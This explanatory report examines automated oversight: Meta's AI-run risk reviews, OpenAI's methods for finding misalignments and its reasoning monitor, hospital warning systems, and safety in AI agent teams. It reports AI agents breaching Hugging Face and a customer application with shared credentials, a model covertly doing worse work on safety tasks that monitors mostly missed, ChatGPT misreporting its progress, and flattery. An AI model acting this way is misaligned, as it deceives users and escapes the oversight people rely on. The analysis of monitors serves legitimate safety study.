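In 2025, Meta extended automation from code to judgements about whether a new feature might invade users' privacy, harm children or spread falsehoods. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Previously, risk assessors had to approve a feature before it went to billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has done so. People still review some projects, for example when the risks are new or the team asks for a human review.

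Current and former employees objected. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, said most engineers are not privacy experts and Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen earlier self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", but he thought some automation could improve the process. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (2025) that AI is not suited to this task.

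Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The audits are the most convincing part of the reply because they could reveal what the system misses. The promise to automate only low-risk decisions is weaker because, in most cases, the system now classifies the risk using answers from the team that wants to launch. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

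In October 2025, The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025) reported that Meta had laid off more than 100 employees from its risk organisation. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the change, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that AI usually does the first review, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest cases. He claimed "dramatically better outcomes" but gave no figures. Meta's critics have no figures either, because nobody outside the company knows how many harmful features the human reviewers used to let through.

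### Searching for known and unknown faults

OpenAI didn't need to predict risk to search for graders that could read a model's reasoning, because software can check a grader's input directly. But the search found the fault only after OpenAI had released the affected models. Redwood Research thinks the search may well solve this problem permanently, but worries about similar mistakes that nobody has written a check for.

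OpenAI has also tried to find faults that nobody has identified yet. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which a language model reads past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow this, and picks out those in which the user became more frustrated or upset. It then looks for anything ChatGPT did wrong that might explain the change, rates the severity from 0 to 7 and groups similar cases.

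In one case, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, then contradicted itself about its progress while the user waited for hours. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells. The code would have looked fine to most reviewers, and the problem only became clear when the user complained about the lost data.

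Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as ordinary ones to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. That is a weak signal on its own, because if 2% of ordinary conversations contained a violation, only about 4% of these would. The method therefore depends heavily on the model that reads them afterwards. Newer models were better at finding violations than older ones in OpenAI's tests, but the test set contained more bad behaviour than real traffic does, so the results don't show how many false alarms the method would raise in practice.

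The method is also likely to miss faults that users enjoy, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update, which would have improved many users' moods. It can't find errors in training or internal tests unless they eventually affect a conversation.

### Would OpenAI's new monitor have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI claims that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say which event would have triggered the page, but its timeline includes several that could have.

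| Event (UTC) | Time before a Hugging Face server first revealed its internal settings |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06: agents reach the internet again | 77 hours |
| 8 July, 16:01: agents start a new message board | 61 hours |
| 9 July, 08:30: agents run commands in a customer's application on Modal | 44 hours |
| 10 July, 09:41: agents share 14 working Hugging Face credentials | 19 hours |

Any of the first three would fit the claim. The credentials would also fit if the breach began with the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server, about 11 hours after the server exposed its settings. The difference matters to Modal's customer because a page on 8 July could have prevented the intrusion into its application, while one on 10 July would have come too late.

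A monitor would plausibly have flagged something in those days. The agents discussed their plans at length on the message board, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. In preliminary experiments, a separate OpenAI tool that checks risky actions before a coding agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested.

But OpenAI has also said that it used hindsight from this incident to improve the monitor's recall, the share of real problems it catches. The company therefore tested the monitor on a case that had helped to shape it, so the result is little evidence that the monitor would catch a new one.

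OpenAI has not published how often the monitor raises false alarms, either. A monitor could have caught the July attack and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. For example, if it wrongly flagged one agent run in 1,000 and the company made 100,000 runs a day, staff would have 100 false alarms to review each day. At half an hour each, that would take 50 hours of staff time a day.

A fairer test would run the unchanged monitor on a mix of ordinary runs and incidents that nobody had used to improve it. It would also be useful to know whether the monitor would have caught the agents' first notes in May, because an alert then could have come before OpenAI trained its persistent model with access to the message board.

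A timely alert helps only if people act on it. OpenAI's staff already had an alert on 27 June, so the newer 30-minute rule might have changed their decision more than a better monitor would have.

### What hospitals learned from automatic warnings

Hospitals have better evidence on whether automatic warnings improve outcomes, because they treat many patients and record how many die. One of the most encouraging studies comes from Kaiser Permanente, an American health system that introduced warning software in 19 hospitals (Escobar et al., 2020). Every hour, the software used patients' records to estimate their risk of deteriorating within 12 hours, and it flagged those whose risk was at least 8%.

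Specially trained nurses in a remote centre checked each flag and phoned a rapid-response nurse at the hospital if it looked serious. Ward staff did not see the flags. The researchers compared flagged patients with similar patients at hospitals where the system was not yet in use. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower with the system, which the researchers estimated had prevented about 520 deaths a year. The study was not randomised, and it can't separate the effect of the score from that of the nurses who checked it.

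Later randomised trials have had mixed results. In a trial of 6,030 patients, Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested a pop-up alert that told doctors when a patient showed signs of acute kidney injury. The alerts did not reduce deaths or other serious outcomes overall. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients died with the alerts and 8.6% without, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The alerts may not have helped overall because acute kidney injury has no specific treatment, so doctors could do little in response.

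Two other trials found a benefit. Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced an electronic warning for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia in random order. After adjusting for other differences, they found 15% fewer deaths. In 74 American hospital units, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) tested a score based on nurses' records, such as how often they checked a patient and when they added a comment. Patients in units with the score had a 36% lower risk of death. A lab could similarly treat unusual attention from experienced staff as a signal, for example when several people independently open the same log.

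Hospitals have also found that a developer's accuracy figures may not apply elsewhere. In 2021, Wong and colleagues independently tested a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals were using. The system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, performing much worse than its developer had reported. OpenAI's claim about its monitor should be tested independently too.

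Labs can learn from Kaiser's design, which put trained people between the software and busy staff and gave them a clear next step when a flag looked real. But a lab may be looking for something that has never happened before, whereas a deteriorating patient shows familiar signs.

### When AI agents make the decisions

AI agents now make many small decisions, such as whether to mention a failed test or work around a missing permission. Monitors can review these decisions but are not enough on their own. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety tasks and that its monitors had mostly missed this. A lab can also try to organise groups of agents to handle problems better in the first place.

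*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) examined why a team of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act instead. Agents in teams checked for problems less often, and when they found one they were more likely to ignore it or pass it on.

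Naming one agent as the safety lead reliably helped, and so did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Appointing a safety lead resembles giving a named employee the right to stop a run. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help.

It is easy to try appointing a safety lead for a team of agents, but someone has to know the team exists first. The agents in the Hugging Face attack organised themselves, so an engineer would never have thought to put one of them in charge of safety.
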